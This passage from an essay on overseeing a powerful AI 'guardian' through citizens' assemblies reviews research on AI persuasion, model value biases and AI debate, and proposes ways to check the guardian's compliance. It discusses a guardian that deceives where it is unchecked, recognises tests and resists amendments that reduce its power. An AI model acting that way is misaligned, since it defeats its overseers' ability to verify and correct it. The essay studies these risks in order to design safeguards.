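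That would make errors easier to find, but it might lose the views of small minorities early. If 2% of people hold a view and sit at random, about 18 of the 100 tables will include any of them, and fewer than two will include more than one, so most of these people would have to make their case alone. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie study (Weinberg, 2026), describes a similar danger using an imagined transit plan. Of 10,000 comments, 200 raise the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary folds them into "community impact". Weinberg notes that no established international standard exists for certifying such tools, and wants organisers to let participants correct summaries before officials see them.

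*Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of a July 2026 workshop, reports that a Japanese party, Team Mirai, uses a chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms it. At the same workshop, a professor described a climate policy assembly of 50 randomly chosen Seoul residents, for whom an AI had sorted and summarised comments from the wider public.

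Other builders want the AI to deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) objects that people must still read, write and come back as a discussion goes on, so it gives each user an AI representative to argue for them. Chwalisz and colleagues would reject this for an assembly because the participant never has to listen to anyone. They doubt that even the Habermas Machine's method counts as deliberation, since its users never meet.

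Their test is whether people are more or less capable once the tool is gone. Translation passes this test easily. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages, and members received AI summaries in their own language after facilitators had reviewed them. An AI that weighs the evidence for members fails the test. They would also keep human experts in charge of drafting the evidence and let AI turn it into podcasts or videos. This division is sensible for ordinary subjects, but under a guardian, the human experts might have learned most of what they know from the AI.

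Critics of the Habermas Machine also object to its goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. This is a practical concern for amendments, because the text that everyone can most easily endorse is often vague, and a guardian would have to decide what the vague words meant.

Using AI in deliberation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of it. An assembly that reviews an AI's powers needs such sceptics to accept its invitation. Stratified selection could reserve seats for them, at least if organisers asked about attitudes to AI before explaining how the sessions would work.

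### How far chatbots move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the leading models of the time shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. For one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

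A second team led by Hackenburg then tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The persuaders included four world debating champions, who had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | Behind the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
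| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | Level with the coached debaters | 4.2 |

The AI normally answered almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI influenced behaviour as well as opinions, raising more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behaviour.

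Such experiments pay people to discuss a subject they might never have raised. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot, which for some users had secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks this moved support for a monthly payment by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. When the chatbot openly argued its case to other participants in a single conversation at the end, support moved by 21 points. The secret instructions had little effect mainly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. Even after the researchers added prompts to encourage talk about the economy,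 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned the policy.

This is fairly reassuring about voters but much less so about assembly members. Members meet to discuss the subject, so a private briefing from the guardian would resemble the single open conversation. Suppose 55% of humanity would back the exemption after a fair process, and the guardian's briefings cut support among members to 45%. The chance of a majority in an assembly of 100 would then fall from 82% to 13%. The real effect could well be smaller, because members would also hear opponents and one another, whereas these experiments paired each person with a single persuader.

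Voters would also be at some risk. Velez and colleagues chose a policy that few people were discussing, but users would raise the mandate themselves in the weeks before a vote on it. An effect of two or three points would have been enough to decide British Columbia's 2005 referendum.

### The adviser's own values

An AI adviser could get every fact right and still reflect unusual values. Landemore's essay in Noema cites an investigation by The Economist that put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. The survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. According to the passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), The Economist placed the models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic security and safety to concern with personal freedom.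 Many models gave more extreme answers than the average person in the 88 countries compared, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it would brief an assembly. If they do, the harm would probably come from what the briefing emphasizes. For example, a model that gives little weight to religious objections to altering living things could describe them in one accurate sentence and write a page about vaccines.

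AI advisers from rival countries may not balance out each other's cultural biases. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that American values persist in Chinese models. If China and the United States each supplied the assembly with an AI adviser, the two models' answers could be closer to each other than to the views of a farmer in Niger.

### Rival advisers

Landemore suggests using several models, since their disagreements would leave a record for people to check. She concedes that a few companies would control all of them. Researchers have tested a simple version, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right.

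*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological developments that most know little about. One was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which some scientists consider very dangerous. People who read a short debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, true or not, didn't improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than a single adviser, with human judges right 70.1% of the time.

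Debate therefore helps, but 57.6% is only slightly better than a coin toss, which is too weak a basis for loosening a catastrophic limit. An ordinary group might do better, because the researchers deliberately recruited about half their judges from people who started with the wrong general belief. But both debaters were copies of one model, so they share blind spots, and neither will point out a mistake that both make.

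A rival would also have to argue well for a side it might not believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that a rival that agreed with the guardian would be a weaker opponent. This would be harmless if the guardian were right, but dangerous if both were wrong.

The method is meant for two equally capable systems. Goertzel's Nanny would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and an equally capable AI might well count as such a threat. Founders who want a real opponent for the Nanny would have to provide for one in its mandate from the start and accept the risk of a second very powerful AI.

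### Sessions without AI, and laboratories outside the guardian's control

A simpler remedy is to let the guardian give evidence only in public and in writing, with the same word limit as its human critics and no private conversations with members. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with a slowed-down AI suggest that this would remove much of its advantage in persuasion, though nobody has tried the rule in an assembly. Teaching members about AI beforehand may also help, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect.

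Ireland's and British Columbia's assemblies met without any AI, but no experiment appears to have tested whether human-only sessions undo an AI's influence after it has testified. More than a third of the effect in the 2025 experiments lasted a month, so a weekend without screens probably wouldn't remove it. It would be better for members to hear human witnesses first and record their opinions in private before the guardian testifies. Organisers could then at least see how far the guardian had changed those opinions.

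Independent laboratories could test the guardian's factual claims. For instance, three laboratories in different countries could have narrow permission to study small quantities of the banned strains, and the guardian would submit a sealed prediction before each experiment. Over the years, comparing the predictions with the results would give members the record they need to judge whether the guardian's testimony is reliable or reflexive. This proposal has several weaknesses. A deceptive guardian could make honest predictions about whatever would be checked and lie about the rest. The laboratories' staff would depend on the permission for their jobs. The founders would also be allowing, on a small scale, research they had judged too dangerous.

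### Checking that the guardian has changed

Even a well-informed assembly achieves nothing if the guardian doesn't carry out its amendment as written. The closest precedent for turning public opinion into an AI's rules is a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. So ordinary people can supply rules that change a model's behavior without necessarily making it worse.

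The experiment is weaker evidence about amendments. Someone had to turn the public's views into principles suitable for training, and whoever does that has some of the drafter's power. The participants were all American and could not require Anthropic to adopt the result. A small team again wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. The experiment also showed only a tendency towards less biased answers. An exemption needs much more reliable compliance, because a guardian that followed it nine times out of ten would shut down a lawful laboratory the tenth time.

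As a stricter check, the guardian could state before ratification how it would rule on a few hundred invented cases, such as a strain that reproduces very slightly outside its culture, or a thirteenth laboratory that shares a building with the twelfth. The assembly would mark the rulings it hadn't intended and tighten the text. Voters could then see the rulings alongside the amendment. People have tried returning summaries to their authors, but nobody has extended that practice to testing an amendment this way.

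After ratification, inspectors would test the guardian on new cases. If it made no mistakes in 300, they could be 95% confident that it would go wrong in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. But this assumes that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and a capable AI might recognise a test. Inspectors would therefore also need to compare its real decisions with independent records of which laboratories had opened and which it had closed. Tools that examine a model's internal workings might eventually reveal whether it was still pursuing the old rule. Landemore and Tessler's team both mention such tools for checking AI mediators, which would be far easier to check than a guardian.

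If an inspection failed, the inspectors might have no way to make the guardian comply. Founders could reduce that risk by rehearsing in the guardian's first year, while people could still switch it off. An assembly could propose a harmless amendment, voters could ratify it, and inspectors could check whether the guardian obeyed. Success would be encouraging, but a guardian that accepted a trivial amendment might still resist one that reduced its power.
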